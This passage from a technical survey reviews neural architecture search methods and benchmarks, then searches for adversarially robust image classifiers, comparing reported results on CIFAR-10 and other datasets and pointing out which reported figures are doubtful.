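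Six edges with five options each give $5^6$ = 15,625 cells, but many are duplicates. If the edge from node 0 to node 1 uses the zeroize operation, nothing reaches node 1, so all 25 combinations of operations on its two outgoing edges give the same cell. If that edge is a skip connection, node 1 is a copy of node 0, so swapping the operations on the edges from these two nodes to node 2 changes nothing. After removing such duplicates, Dong and Yang counted 6,466 distinct cells.

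### Reinforcement learning

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) brought NAS to wide attention. Its controller is a small recurrent network that generates an architecture one choice at a time, with each choice as an input to the next. For the cell above, the controller would sample six choices, each from a softmax over the five operations. The search then trains the resulting network and uses its validation accuracy as the reward for a REINFORCE update of the controller.

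In Zoph and Le's experiments on CIFAR-10, the controller designed whole networks, choosing the number of filters in each layer, their height and width, and the skip connections between layers. Each network trained for 50 passes through the data. The reward was the cube of its best validation accuracy over the last five passes. Cubing widens the gaps between good networks, so accuracies of 90% and 95% become 0.73 and 0.86. To reduce noise, they subtracted a running average of earlier accuracies from the reward.

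After the search had trained 12,800 networks, Zoph and Le tuned the best one's training settings with a small grid search and reached a test error of 4.47%. They then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which made the network five times as large and lowered the error to 3.65%. The best comparable hand-designed network, a DenseNet, had an error of 3.74%, and a more parameter-efficient DenseNet had 3.46%. So the search roughly matched the best human designs, but only after Zoph and Le enlarged the network.

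The search ran on 800 GPUs at once. Zoph and Le do not report how long it took. In their surveys, White and colleagues say two weeks, and Elsken and colleagues say three to four. *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020) lists 22,400 GPU-days for what is probably the same search, since 800 GPUs running for 28 days would use exactly that much. It lists only 27 GPU-days for a later evolutionary method on the same dataset.

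### Regularized evolution

Evolution replaces the controller with a population of trained networks. The version by Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, called *regularized evolution*, would search the space of cells as follows:

1. Train a few random cells, for example ten, and record their validation accuracy.
2. Draw a random sample from the population and take the best cell in it as the parent.
3. Copy the parent and change the operation on one edge. Every cell has 6 × 4 = 24 such neighbours.
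4. Train the new cell and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest cell, even if it is the best, and return to step 2.

Step 5 is unusual because it removes the oldest cell rather than the worst. Training is noisy, so a mediocre cell sometimes gets a high score by luck. If the search removed the worst cell, a lucky one could stay and produce offspring indefinitely. Removing the oldest means a design lasts only if its descendants also score well in their own training runs.

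Real and colleagues compared evolution with reinforcement learning and random search. In their survey, Elsken and colleagues report that evolution and reinforcement learning reached about the same final accuracy, but evolution found good networks sooner and produced smaller ones. White and colleagues, in another survey, say only that evolution performed better. According to both surveys, searches like these take thousands of GPU-days when every network is trained from scratch.

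### DARTS

DARTS (differentiable architecture search), by Liu, Simonyan and Yang, turns the choice of operations into something that gradient descent can optimize. Instead of picking one operation for an edge, it runs all five and mixes the results:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'} \exp(\alpha_{o'})} \; o(x)$$

Each edge has its own five numbers $\alpha_o$, so 30 numbers describe the whole mixture. Training alternates between two updates. One lowers the training loss by changing the weights $\theta$. The other lowers the validation loss by changing $\alpha$. An exact meta-gradient for $\alpha$ would require training the weights to convergence after every change, so DARTS looks only one step ahead:

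$$\nabla_\alpha L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(\alpha), \alpha\big) \approx \nabla_\alpha L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta - \xi \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta, \alpha),\, \alpha\big)$$

Here $\xi$ is the learning rate for that step. A faster "first-order" version sets it to zero, which ignores the effect of $\alpha$ on the weights.

A toy problem shows how these approximations change the meta-gradient. Suppose the training loss is $(\theta - \alpha)^2/2$ and the validation loss is $(\theta - 1)^2/2$, with $\theta$ and $\alpha$ both starting at 0. Training to convergence makes $\theta$ equal to $\alpha$, so the true meta-gradient is $\alpha - 1 = -1$, and $\alpha$ should rise. Looking one training step ahead with $\xi = 0.1$ gives −0.1, which has the right sign but is a tenth of the size. The first-order version gives zero, because $\alpha$ affects the validation loss here only through the weights,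 and $\alpha$ never moves. In a real network, $\alpha$ also affects the validation loss directly, so the first-order version does learn something.

At the end of the search, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest $\alpha$ on each edge and trains the resulting network from scratch. Keeping only one operation can discard much of the weight on an edge. Suppose an edge ends with a weight of 0.30 on the skip connection, 0.25 on each of two convolutions and 0.10 on each of the other operations. DARTS keeps the skip connection, although the two convolutions had a combined weight of 0.50.

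Dong and Yang ran both versions of DARTS on their space three times, and each run selected a skip connection for every edge. Node 1 then equals the input $x$, node 2 equals $2x$ and node 3 equals $4x$, so the cell multiplies its input by four and learns nothing. The resulting network reached 54.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.4% for the best cell in the space. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Dong and Yang used DARTS's original settings, which were chosen for a different space. But White and colleagues cite several other papers in which DARTS favoured skip connections, perhaps because these connections help gradients pass through the large mixed network.

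Researchers have proposed many repairs. One stops the search early, and another keeps the operation whose removal lowers accuracy most, instead of the one with the largest $\alpha$. GDAS samples a single operation per edge with Gumbel-softmax, which A² uses to choose attack moves. GDAS reached 93.6% in Dong and Yang's test. White and colleagues complain that nobody has compared these repairs fairly on a large scale.

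### Random and local search

Random search draws architectures at random, trains them and keeps the best. If the scores are accurate, the best of $k$ draws is on average in the top $100/k$ percent of the space, however large the space is. A hundred draws from the 15,625 cells should therefore yield one of the best 156 or so.

Local search starts from one cell, trains all 24 of its neighbours, moves to the best and repeats until no neighbour is better. It can get stuck at a cell that is better than its neighbours but isn't the best in the whole space, but White and colleagues cite studies in which it was a strong baseline on both small and large spaces.

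### Cheaper estimates

Training every candidate fully is what makes a search expensive, and adversarial training would multiply the cost by ten or more. The obvious saving is to train for less time. Dong and Yang measured how well validation accuracy after short training predicts the test accuracy of a fully trained network on CIFAR-10:

| Passes through the data | Length of the learning-rate schedule | Correlation with final test accuracy |
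|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 200 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.79 |
| 150 | 200 | 0.89 |
| 175 | 200 | 0.98 |

Accuracy after twelve passes over the training data predicts the final accuracy as well as accuracy after 150 passes does, if the learning rate falls to zero within those twelve. If training stops partway through a longer schedule, the learning rate is still high and the accuracy predicts the final accuracy less well.

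This matters for *successive halving*, which trains many candidates briefly, drops the worse half, doubles the training of the rest and repeats. Starting with 64 cells at 3 passes each and ending with one cell at 192 takes 768 passes in total, compared with 12,288 for training all 64 to the end. But if every cell follows one long schedule, the early rounds rank cells by the half-finished runs that predict poorly.

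*Weight sharing* saves much more compute. A *supernet* contains all five operations on all six edges, so it includes each of the 15,625 possible cells. After training the supernet once, one can score any cell by switching off the other operations and measuring accuracy with the trained weights. Adding a sixth operation would increase the compute needed to train the supernet by a fifth but triple the number of cells. ENAS, an early weight-sharing method, kept Zoph and Le's recurrent controller but scored its proposals with shared weights. DARTS also uses weight sharing. According to Elsken and colleagues, weight sharing reduces the compute needed from thousands of GPU-days to a few.

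The method works only if cells rank in roughly the same order with shared weights as they do when trained separately. Dong and Yang measured the correlation between the two rankings for four methods. With the supernet from DARTS, it was close to zero. With GDAS and a related method, SETN, which also train only sampled parts of the supernet at each step, it was 0.81 and 0.90. These high correlations appeared only when Dong and Yang recomputed, for each batch of validation images, the mean and variance that the networks use to rescale the values in each layer. With statistics saved from training, the correlations fell to 0.25 and 0.09.

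Even with a correlation of 0.90, the cells that SETN selected with fresh statistics averaged only 86.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A correlation over the whole space can be high because terrible cells are easy to tell from decent ones, but a search has to tell the best cells from good ones. Elsken and colleagues add that a supernet can reinforce early biases in the search, because the shared weights of cells favoured at the start get more training, and those cells then score better.

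The estimates that need the least computation involve no training. A *training-free score*, or zero-cost proxy, uses at most one batch of images and often takes less than five seconds per network. One of the best-known, synflow, multiplies the absolute values of the initial weights along each path from input to output, then adds up the products. If a network has one input, one output and two hidden units, with weights of 0.5 and 2 along one path and −1 and 0.5 along the other, its score is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Adding a third hidden unit could raise the score but not lower it, which helps explain why such scores tend to be higher for larger networks, a bias that White and colleagues report for several of them. They also report that counting a network's parameters or arithmetic operations does surprisingly well compared with the leading scores. Training-free scores may be more useful as one part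 of a search than as its only guide.

### How much the search itself contributes

The main criticism of NAS is that random search does nearly as well. Li and Talwalkar argued this in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, and showed that random search is highly competitive when it also uses shared weights. Earlier comparisons had also found small differences. Elsken and colleagues cite a study by Real and colleagues, in which CIFAR-10 test error was about 4% for random search and 3.5% for evolution and reinforcement learning, and another study in which it was 3.9% for random search and 3.75% for evolution.

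Dong and Yang's results allow a closer look. Every method searched on CIFAR-10, and the table shows how well the chosen cells did there and on CIFAR-100:

| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Search time on one GPU (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best cell for each dataset | 94.37 | 73.51 | – |
| Hand-designed ResNet cell | 93.97 | 70.86 | – |
| Regularized evolution | 93.92 | 71.84 | 3.3 |
| REINFORCE, without a recurrent controller | 93.85 | 71.71 | 3.3 |
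| Random search | 93.70 | 71.04 | 3.3 |
| GDAS | 93.61 | 70.70 | 8.8 |
| Random search with shared weights | 84.07 | 52.31 | 2.2 |
| DARTS, first-order | 54.30 | 15.61 | 3.2 |
| ENAS | 53.89 | 13.96 | 3.9 |

Random search beat every method with shared weights, and was 0.2 points behind evolution on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 behind on CIFAR-100. Evolution's lead is real, because Dong and Yang averaged over 500 runs of each. But single runs varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10. If the results are roughly normally distributed, one run of evolution would beat one run of random search about two times in three, so a paper that reported one run of each could easily have got the order wrong. On CIFAR-10, none of the searches beat the ResNet cell on average.

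Random search does well because people fill the search space with operations and layouts known to be good, so an average architecture in it is good too. *Neural Architecture Search for Dense Prediction Tasks in Computer Vision* (2022) gives the same explanation. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci tested this in 2020 by measuring the average accuracy of randomly sampled architectures. According to White and colleagues' summary of the findings, architectures in the DARTS space differ little in accuracy, and elaborate search strategies improve only marginally on the average of random samples.

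Yang, Esperança and Carlucci also found that, in the DARTS space, tuning the training settings improved accuracy more than searching for an architecture did. Elsken and colleagues had suspected this, and listed several training changes, including a smoother learning-rate schedule and stronger data augmentation, that substantially improve results on CIFAR-10 with any architecture. When a new architecture comes with a new training recipe, the recipe may account for most of the improvement. Gains from a larger network can also be mistaken for gains from a better architecture. When Zoph and Le added filters to their network, its error fell by 0.82 points, nine times its final lead over the comparable DenseNet. The risk of crediting the architecture wrongly is probably greater in adversarial training, because robust accuracy is so sensitive to settings such as weight decay.

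The criticism applies more to some search spaces than to others. Zoph and Le compared their controller with random search on a language-modelling task with about $6 \times 10^{16}$ possible cells, and the controller's best networks were clearly better. White and colleagues cite two later studies in which random search did poorly on large, varied spaces. Finding a network in the top 1% of a space is useful only if the networks in that top 1% perform well. A narrow space built from proven parts is easy to search but leaves little to discover, while an open one might contain something new but takes far more computation to explore.

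### Tabular benchmarks and common protocols

One response to the criticism is the *tabular benchmark*, which lists every architecture in a search space with its accuracy after training. A search strategy can look up each result instead of training the network, so fair comparisons take much less compute. NAS-Bench-101, the first large tabular benchmark, covers 423,624 architectures. Dong and Yang's benchmark covers all 15,625 cells on three datasets. With it, evolution or random search finishes in a fraction of a second, which let Dong and Yang run each 500 times. The search times of 3.3 hours in the table are the training time that the lookups replaced.

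For spaces too large to list in full, researchers build a *surrogate benchmark* by training a sample of networks and fitting a model that predicts the performance of the rest. The one for the DARTS space is based on 60,000 trained networks. Weight-sharing methods benefit less from these benchmarks because they still have to train their supernet.

Evolution outperformed REINFORCE, and REINFORCE outperformed random search, on both NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201. So the search strategy matters, though less than early papers suggested.

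Researchers have also agreed on rules for experiments. White and colleagues recommend that competing methods use the same search space, data split and training procedure, and that every comparison include random search and the average of random samples. They also recommend repeating the search with several seeds, releasing all the code, and tuning the search method's own settings on one dataset and keeping them fixed for the others.

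Published tables let anyone look up the best cell and design a method that favors it. Dong and Yang therefore ask users not to penalize or reward particular operations. For example, limiting the number of skip connections would keep DARTS from failing on their benchmark but might not help elsewhere. White and colleagues warn that the whole field could overfit in the same way if it relies on a few benchmarks.

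The tables have limits even when everyone follows the rules. Dong and Yang trained all the cells with identical settings, which may favour some over others, and searching for settings and architectures together is much harder. In the first release, they trained 6,219 of the cells only once, so part of the best cell's lead could be luck. The accuracies also come from ordinary training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) filled this gap in *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training* by training the 6,466 distinct cells against PGD.

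## Searching for robust architectures

A search for robust architectures works like an ordinary architecture search, except that candidates have to be scored on robustness. Few teams have enough compute to fully adversarially train every candidate, so most methods use a signal that takes less compute, such as performance with shared weights that have already been adversarially trained, or a measure of how sharply a network's output changes in response to small changes in its input.

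### Sampling from a robust supernet

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, applied adversarial training to a supernet, the large network that contains every candidate. Their cell has 14 edges. Each edge can carry a separable convolution (a convolution with fewer weights than usual), a skip connection, both or neither, which allows $4^{14}$, or about 270 million, cells. The method works as follows:

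1. Draw a batch of images and switch off a random selection of the supernet's operations.
2. Run seven PGD steps against the sub-network that remains.
3. Update that sub-network's weights on the perturbed images, and return to step 1.
4. Once the supernet has finished training, draw 1,000 sub-networks at random. Train each against PGD for three more passes through the data, then measure its accuracy under PGD on validation images.

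The extra training in step 4 matters because shared weights are a compromise between all the candidates. It raised robust accuracy considerably, to an average of 50.3%. The 1,000 short runs add up to 3,000 passes, about as many as in 27 full training runs of 110 passes each.

Guo and colleagues used these networks to find out what robust cells have in common. They fitted a linear classifier to the 300 most robust and 300 least robust networks, predicting each network's group from its 28 on/off settings. The classifier was correct for 98.7% of them. Almost all its weights were positive, so adding nearly any operation made it more likely to classify a network as robust. Robust accuracy also rose with a cell's *density*, the share of possible connections that it uses. But a denser cell usually has more convolutions, and therefore more parameters and computation. Robust accuracy rose steadily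 with the number of convolutions too, so density may partly measure size.

Letting every cell in the network differ makes the search space far too large to sample in this way. Guo and colleagues therefore filtered candidates before the extra training, using a matrix that records how strongly each input channel of cell $l$ coincides with each output channel, averaged over the $h \times w$ positions in the image:

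$$G_l(x) = \frac{1}{hw} \sum_{s,t} F^{\text{in}}_{l,s,t}(x)\, F^{\text{out}}_{l,s,t}(x)^{\top}, \qquad D_l = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \big\lVert G_l(x) - G_l(x') \big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $x'$ is the attacked version of $x$. A small $D_l$ means the attack hardly changes how the cell processes the image. Across 50 networks, those with a smaller distance in the deeper cells tended to have a smaller gap between clean and robust accuracy. However, a smaller gap does not always mean a better network. A network with 60% clean and 40% robust accuracy has a smaller gap than one with 85% and 52%, but both of its accuracies are lower.

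The best network from this search, RobNet-free, reached 82.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 52.6% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. DenseNet-121, a hand-designed network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, reached 82.7% and 47.5%. Guo and colleagues ran their experiments before AutoAttack was released, so they measured robustness with PGD and similar attacks.

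### Adding a robustness term to DARTS

A robust version of DARTS can add a penalty $S$, for sensitivity to small changes in the input, to the validation loss that guides the architecture parameters $\alpha$:

$$\min_\alpha \; L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(\alpha), \alpha\big) + \gamma\, S\big(\theta^*(\alpha), \alpha\big)$$

Hosseini, Yang and Xie (2020) tried two measures of sensitivity in *DSRNA*. One comes from a *certified bound*, a distance within which no perturbation can change the model's answer. The two-feature classifier from the first section gives the input (0.5, 0.3) a score of 0.7, and an attacker with budget $r$ can lower that score by at most $3r$, so the answer is safe for any budget below 0.7/3, or about 0.23. A deep network has no such simple formula, so Hosseini and colleagues bound the output of each operation from above and below by linear functions and chain these bounds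 through the network. The search then favors architectures with a larger certified distance.

Their other measure uses the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For an attack that can change each pixel value by up to $\epsilon$, it is

$$S = \frac{\epsilon}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\lVert \nabla_x f_k(x_i) \big\rVert_1$$

where $f_k$ is the $k$-th of $K$ outputs. For a linear classifier with one output, this is exactly the largest change that an attacker can cause, but for a deep network it is only a first-order approximation. A network can also lower the measure without becoming more robust. Halving all its logits halves every derivative but changes no decision, although the validation loss discourages this by rewarding confident correct answers.

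The Jacobian version takes much less computation. The search with certified bounds took 4 GPU-days, while the paper reports both 0.4 and 1.0 GPU-days for the Jacobian search. The resulting networks had almost the same average certified distance on CIFAR-10, 0.0049 with certified bounds and 0.0048 with the Jacobian, compared with 0.0024 for one of the RobNets. But 0.0049 is only about 1.2/255, so these certificates guarantee nothing at the usual budget of 8/255.

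Hosseini and colleagues report 97.4% clean accuracy and 59.9% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack for the network found with certified bounds. These figures are hard to believe together, because the paper describes 600 epochs of training but mentions no adversarial training, and networks trained without it normally have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255. Perhaps the robust figure comes from a separate, adversarially trained network, or the attack failed. The FGSM comparison is also unfair, because it uses a budget of 2/255 for the new networks but copies RobNet's results at 8/255.

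Mok, Na and colleagues (2021), in *AdvRush*, penalize curvature instead. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss to about

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

Suppose two networks have the same loss and a slope of 1 at some input, but one has no curvature and the other a curvature of 20. A perturbation of 0.3 raises the first loss by 0.3 and the second by 1.2. Computing $H$ for a whole image would take too long, so AdvRush measures how much the gradient changes after a step in the FGSM direction:

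$$S = \big\lVert \nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x) \big\rVert, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))}{\lVert \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x)) \rVert}$$

Mok and colleagues set $h$ to 1.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, this changes each value by 0.027, or about 7/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The measure therefore covers roughly the region an attacker can reach. However, very large logits can also make the loss flat, so a low penalty can reflect gradient masking rather than robustness.

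AdvRush runs plain DARTS for 50 epochs, then adds the penalty for another 10. The search needs no adversarial training. After training against seven-step PGD, the network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 50.0% under AutoAttack, about 3 points more than RobNet-free. When plain DARTS ran for the same 60 epochs, the resulting network's clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD was only 1.0 point lower. The penalty itself may therefore add little robustness.

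*Robust Neural Architecture Search* (2023) also adds a robustness term but uses random noise instead of adversarial examples to shorten the search. Noise may miss differences between candidates that an attack would reveal.

### Balancing two losses

A fixed $\gamma$ can improve robustness at the expense of clean accuracy, or the reverse. ARNAS, the method that Ou, Feng and Sun (2024) introduced in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, recomputes the balance at every step. It trains the supernet against PGD and computes two gradients with respect to $\alpha$: $g_c$ for the clean validation loss, and $g_r$ for the adversarial validation loss multiplied by 0.1. The architecture then moves against the shortest vector of the form $\gamma g_c + (1-\gamma) g_r$, which has

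$$\gamma^* = \max\left(\min\left(\frac{(g_r - g_c)^\top g_r}{\lVert g_r - g_c \rVert^2},\; 1\right),\; 0\right)$$

Suppose $g_c = (1, 0)$ and $g_r = (-2, 1)$. Their sum is $(-1, 1)$, and a step against it lowers the adversarial loss but raises the clean loss. The formula gives $\gamma^* = 0.7$ and the vector $(0.1, 0.3)$. A small step against this vector lowers both losses by the same amount. If no direction lowers both, the shortest vector is zero and the architecture does not change.

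People still influence the balance through the factor of 0.1. It makes $g_r$ shorter, and the shortest combination gives more weight to the shorter gradient. Ou and colleagues found that recomputing the balance, instead of using a fixed weight, raised clean accuracy from 85.0% to 85.9% and also improved robust accuracy.

Their other change concerns the search space. Most cell searches repeat one normal cell throughout the network, with *reduction cells* at two points to halve the image's height and width. ARNAS searches for two kinds of normal cell, which Ou and colleagues name "accurate" and "robust". They also changed the number of channels in the three parts of the network. Designers usually double it after each reduction cell, in the ratio 1:2:4, but ARNAS uses 1:2:2. The results on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

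| Normal cells, from input to output | Channel ratio | Clean (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind throughout | 1:2:4 | 83.16 | 51.82 |
| Accurate, accurate, robust | 1:2:4 | 82.99 | 52.36 |
| Accurate, accurate, robust | 1:2:2 | 85.92 | 55.87 |
| Robust, accurate, accurate | 1:2:2 | 81.71 | 52.51 |
| Accurate, robust, accurate | 1:2:2 | 80.36 | 50.74 |

With the usual channels, a second kind of cell added only 0.5 points of robust accuracy, while changing the channels added 3.5. Ou and colleagues did not test a single kind of cell with the new channels, so the separate cells may contribute little. The final network performs 1.27 billion arithmetic operations per image, almost twice as many as AdvRush's, although both have just over 4 million weights.

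The ARNAS network reached 52.66% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but its results on other datasets are less convincing. On SVHN, Ou and colleagues report 92.0% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, whereas Rice and colleagues' PGD training peaked at 61.0%. Such a large difference suggests a problem with the test or with the network's gradients. On Tiny ImageNet, the network reached 50.0% under FGSM but 21.5% under PGD, the lowest PGD result of the three networks compared. A gap that wide usually means a network has learned to resist only one-step attacks.

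### Evolution with cheap estimates

An evolutionary search can keep several architectures with different trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy instead of choosing one balance. One architecture *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose network A has 86% clean and 50% robust accuracy, B has 84% and 52%, and C has 83% and 51%. B dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other, so the search keeps A and B.

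*Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) took this approach and scored robustness under five attacks, but it had to train every candidate. Liu, Cheng and Jin (2022), in *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures*, replaced that training with shared weights from a supernet trained against PGD. Their search minimizes three quantities:

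- the error on clean images, measured on a fifth of the validation set;
- the error on the same images under FGSM, which takes about an eighth of the time of a seven-step PGD attack;
- a prediction of the average of the two errors on the whole validation set.

The prediction comes from a small model that takes a description of the architecture as its input. "Bi-fidelity" refers to the two levels of precision, a part of the validation set and all of it. The search goes as follows:

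1. Measure 200 architectures on the whole validation set and fit the prediction model to the results.
2. Evolve a population of 100 architectures for 20 generations, using the three quantities.
3. Measure ten promising or uncertain architectures on the whole set, refit the model and return to step 2.
4. After three days, measure every undominated architecture on the whole set, discard those that others now dominate, and train the rest from scratch against PGD.

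Liu and colleagues tested whether the third quantity helps. With it, the search ended with 43 or 91 undominated architectures, depending on the type of prediction model, and eight remained after step 4. With only the two direct measurements, the search ended with 13, and four remained. The larger numbers before step 4 are weak evidence that the third quantity helps, because adding any objective, even a random one, makes it harder for one architecture to dominate another. After full training, most networks from the three-objective search dominated those from the two-objective search, which is better evidence.

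Training the supernet took about two days, so the whole search took about five. One of the final networks reached 85.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 52.6% under 100 PGD steps, compared with 83.9% and 51.5% for a ResNet-18. Liu and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-100 and SVHN contradict their claim that the networks are consistently more robust than hand-designed ones there too. On CIFAR-100, five of the six networks were less robust than the ResNet-18 under 100 PGD steps. On SVHN, the six ranged from 52.8% to 66.3%, and a hand-designed MobileNet beat the weakest of them. The best one's accuracy fell from 85.7% under seven PGD steps to 66.3% under 100, so a stronger attack would probably lower it further.

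### Compressing a large network

A search can also start with a large network and remove parts of it. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Sapkota and colleagues, 2024) trained a controller to do this with WideResNets, which have three stages. For each stage, the controller chooses how much of the width and depth to keep, whether to shrink the image at the start, and whether to use a particular hand-designed block. Its inputs describe the large network, its computing requirements, and how much the attack changes the network's output relative to the size of the perturbation.

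The controller's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} q & \text{if the network is within the compute limit} \\ \varepsilon\,(q + 1) - 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad q = C(2-C)\, \frac{A}{A_{\text{large}}}$$

Here $A$ and $A_{\text{large}}$ are the robust accuracies of the compressed and the large network, and $C$ is apparently the share of the large network that the controller removes. Removing half of the network with no loss of robust accuracy gives a $q$ of 0.75. Removing 80% and losing a tenth of the robust accuracy gives 0.86, so a smaller but less robust network can earn a higher reward. The factor $\varepsilon$ falls from 1 to 0 during training. A network that exceeds the compute limit with a $q$ of 0.75 therefore gets a reward of 0.75 at first, −0.125 when $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5, and −1 at the end.

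Wang and colleagues first meta-train the controller for about 45 hours on random combinations of dataset, attack and large network. They then fine-tune it for a specific combination, which takes ten iterations and 3 to 9.5 hours. Each reward is noisy because it is estimated from only 256 images, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points at a robust accuracy of 50%. A three-hour run leaves only 18 minutes for each candidate. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a single pass of PGD training on a WideResNet-34-10 took longer than that, though the hardware may differ.

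The smallest compressed network, with 18.8 million weights, reportedly reached 86.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 57.7% under AutoAttack. The WideResNet-28-10 it was compressed from reached 51.7% under AutoAttack. That would put the smaller network level with Jia and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16, which has 14 times as many weights.

However, there are strong reasons to doubt the robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe generating the adversarial examples by attacking the large network and then testing the compressed one on them. Such transferred examples are usually weaker than those from a direct attack. The compressed network's accuracy under PGD also barely changed with the perturbation budget, falling only from 61.1% at 4/255 to 60.2% at 16/255. This is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs, and a hand-designed baseline shows it too, so the attack is probably at fault rather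 than the architecture.

### Scores that need no training

The penalties in DSRNA and AdvRush and the matrix distance in RobNet all require a supernet with trained weights. Only the matrix distance also requires adversarial examples. A training-free robustness score would measure something similar on a network with random weights.

A score based only on low sensitivity would rank a cell with no connections as the most robust in the search space, because its output never changes and its Jacobian and curvature are therefore zero. The score also has to measure whether the network can learn, and it has to predict sensitivity after adversarial training, which changes the weights to reduce that sensitivity. Researchers can test such predictions on the 6,466 cells that Wu, Liu and colleagues trained against PGD.

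### How the methods compare

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. It omits training-free scores and methods published after 2024, so newer searches may do better. The last column shows AutoAttack results from Ou and colleagues, who adversarially trained most of these architectures in the same way. The clean accuracies of the three baselines also come from their tests.

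| Method | Search cost | Clean (%) | Robust, as first reported (%) | AutoAttack, tests by Ou and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-free, Guo and colleagues | Robust supernet, then a few passes per sampled network | 82.79 | 52.57 (PGD only) | 48.56 |
| DSRNA, certified / Jacobian, Hosseini and colleagues | 4 GPU-days / 0.4 or 1 GPU-day | 97.42 / 97.50 | 59.93 / 59.47 (PGD only) | 44.87 (version not stated) |
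| AdvRush, Mok and colleagues | 60 passes of DARTS without attacks | 87.30 | 50.04 (AutoAttack) | 49.28 |
| Bi-fidelity search, Liu and colleagues | About 5 days | 85.6 | 52.6 (PGD only) | – |
| Compression, Wang and colleagues | 45 hours, plus 3 for CIFAR-10 | 86.32 | 57.66 (AutoAttack, doubtful) | – |
| ARNAS, Ou and colleagues | 50 passes of DARTS with seven-step PGD | 85.92 | 52.66 (AutoAttack) | 52.66 |
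| ResNet-18 | None | 84.09 | – | 43.22 |
| DenseNet-121 | None | 85.95 | – | 47.46 |
| PDARTS | Ordinary search | 85.37 | – | 48.52 |

Most of the differences shrink when the architectures are trained the same way. AdvRush led RobNet-free by 3.0 points in its developers' tests but by only 0.7 in these tests. PDARTS, a refinement of DARTS that searches only for clean accuracy, was as robust as RobNet-free and more robust than DSRNA. ARNAS is the exception. It led PDARTS by 4.1 points, but its developers ran the tests and its network uses more than twice as much computation.

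The tests by Ou and colleagues also show how much weaker attacks can overstate robustness. They included ABanditNAS, a search whose cells can contain denoising blocks and other unusual parts. Its network kept 81.3% accuracy under FGSM and 45.7% under 100 PGD steps, but only 16.0% under AutoAttack. The networks in the table that were tested only against PGD use more ordinary operations, so their accuracy would probably drop less under AutoAttack, but RobNet-free still fell from 51.1% under 100 PGD steps to 48.6% under AutoAttack.

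The training recipe matters as much as the attack. Under 100 PGD steps, a ResNet-18 scored 45.1% in Guo et al., 45.5% in Ou et al., and 51.5% in Liu et al. This 6-point range is larger than most of the gains from searching. The recipe can also reverse a ranking. When Guo et al. enlarged a RobNet to about the size of a WideResNet-28-10, it beat that network by 3.4 points under 100 PGD steps. In Wang et al., which trained with TRADES, the same RobNet trailed the WideResNet by 3.1 points under 20 PGD steps and by 4.2 under AutoAttack.

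### What robust architectures have in common

The searches suggest some rules that people could apply by hand. The first is to connect layers densely, as in RobNet. Tests of DenseNet-121 support this rule. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it was slightly more robust than a WideResNet-28-10 with five times as many weights, and in Ou and colleagues' tests, it was 4.2 points more robust than a ResNet-18. *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also found DenseNets to be the most robust, though the networks it tested had not been adversarially trained.

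The position of convolutions in a cell also matters when their number is limited. In the RobNet experiments, convolutions between consecutive nodes helped more than those that skipped over nodes, but this effect was clear only for cells with up to ten convolutions.

Another rule is to use different structures near the input and the output. Ou and colleagues repeated their search four times and examined the ten best architectures from each. Cells in the first two thirds of the network mostly used separable convolutions. Those in the last third tended to use *dilated* convolutions, which combine pixels that are spaced apart, and had no skip connections. In this search space, dilated convolutions have fewer weights than separable ones. Ou and colleagues think fewer weights near the output make it harder for a perturbation to change the answer.

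Huang, Wang and colleagues had reached a related conclusion by hand in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They varied the depth and width of each stage of a WideResNet-34-10 in a grid search and trained the resulting networks adversarially. According to later papers, they found that adding capacity does not always improve robustness, especially in the last stage, and that for a given number of weights, robustness depends on how the weights are divided between stages. ARNAS, which also searched for the last stage's operations, likewise favors making that stage smaller.

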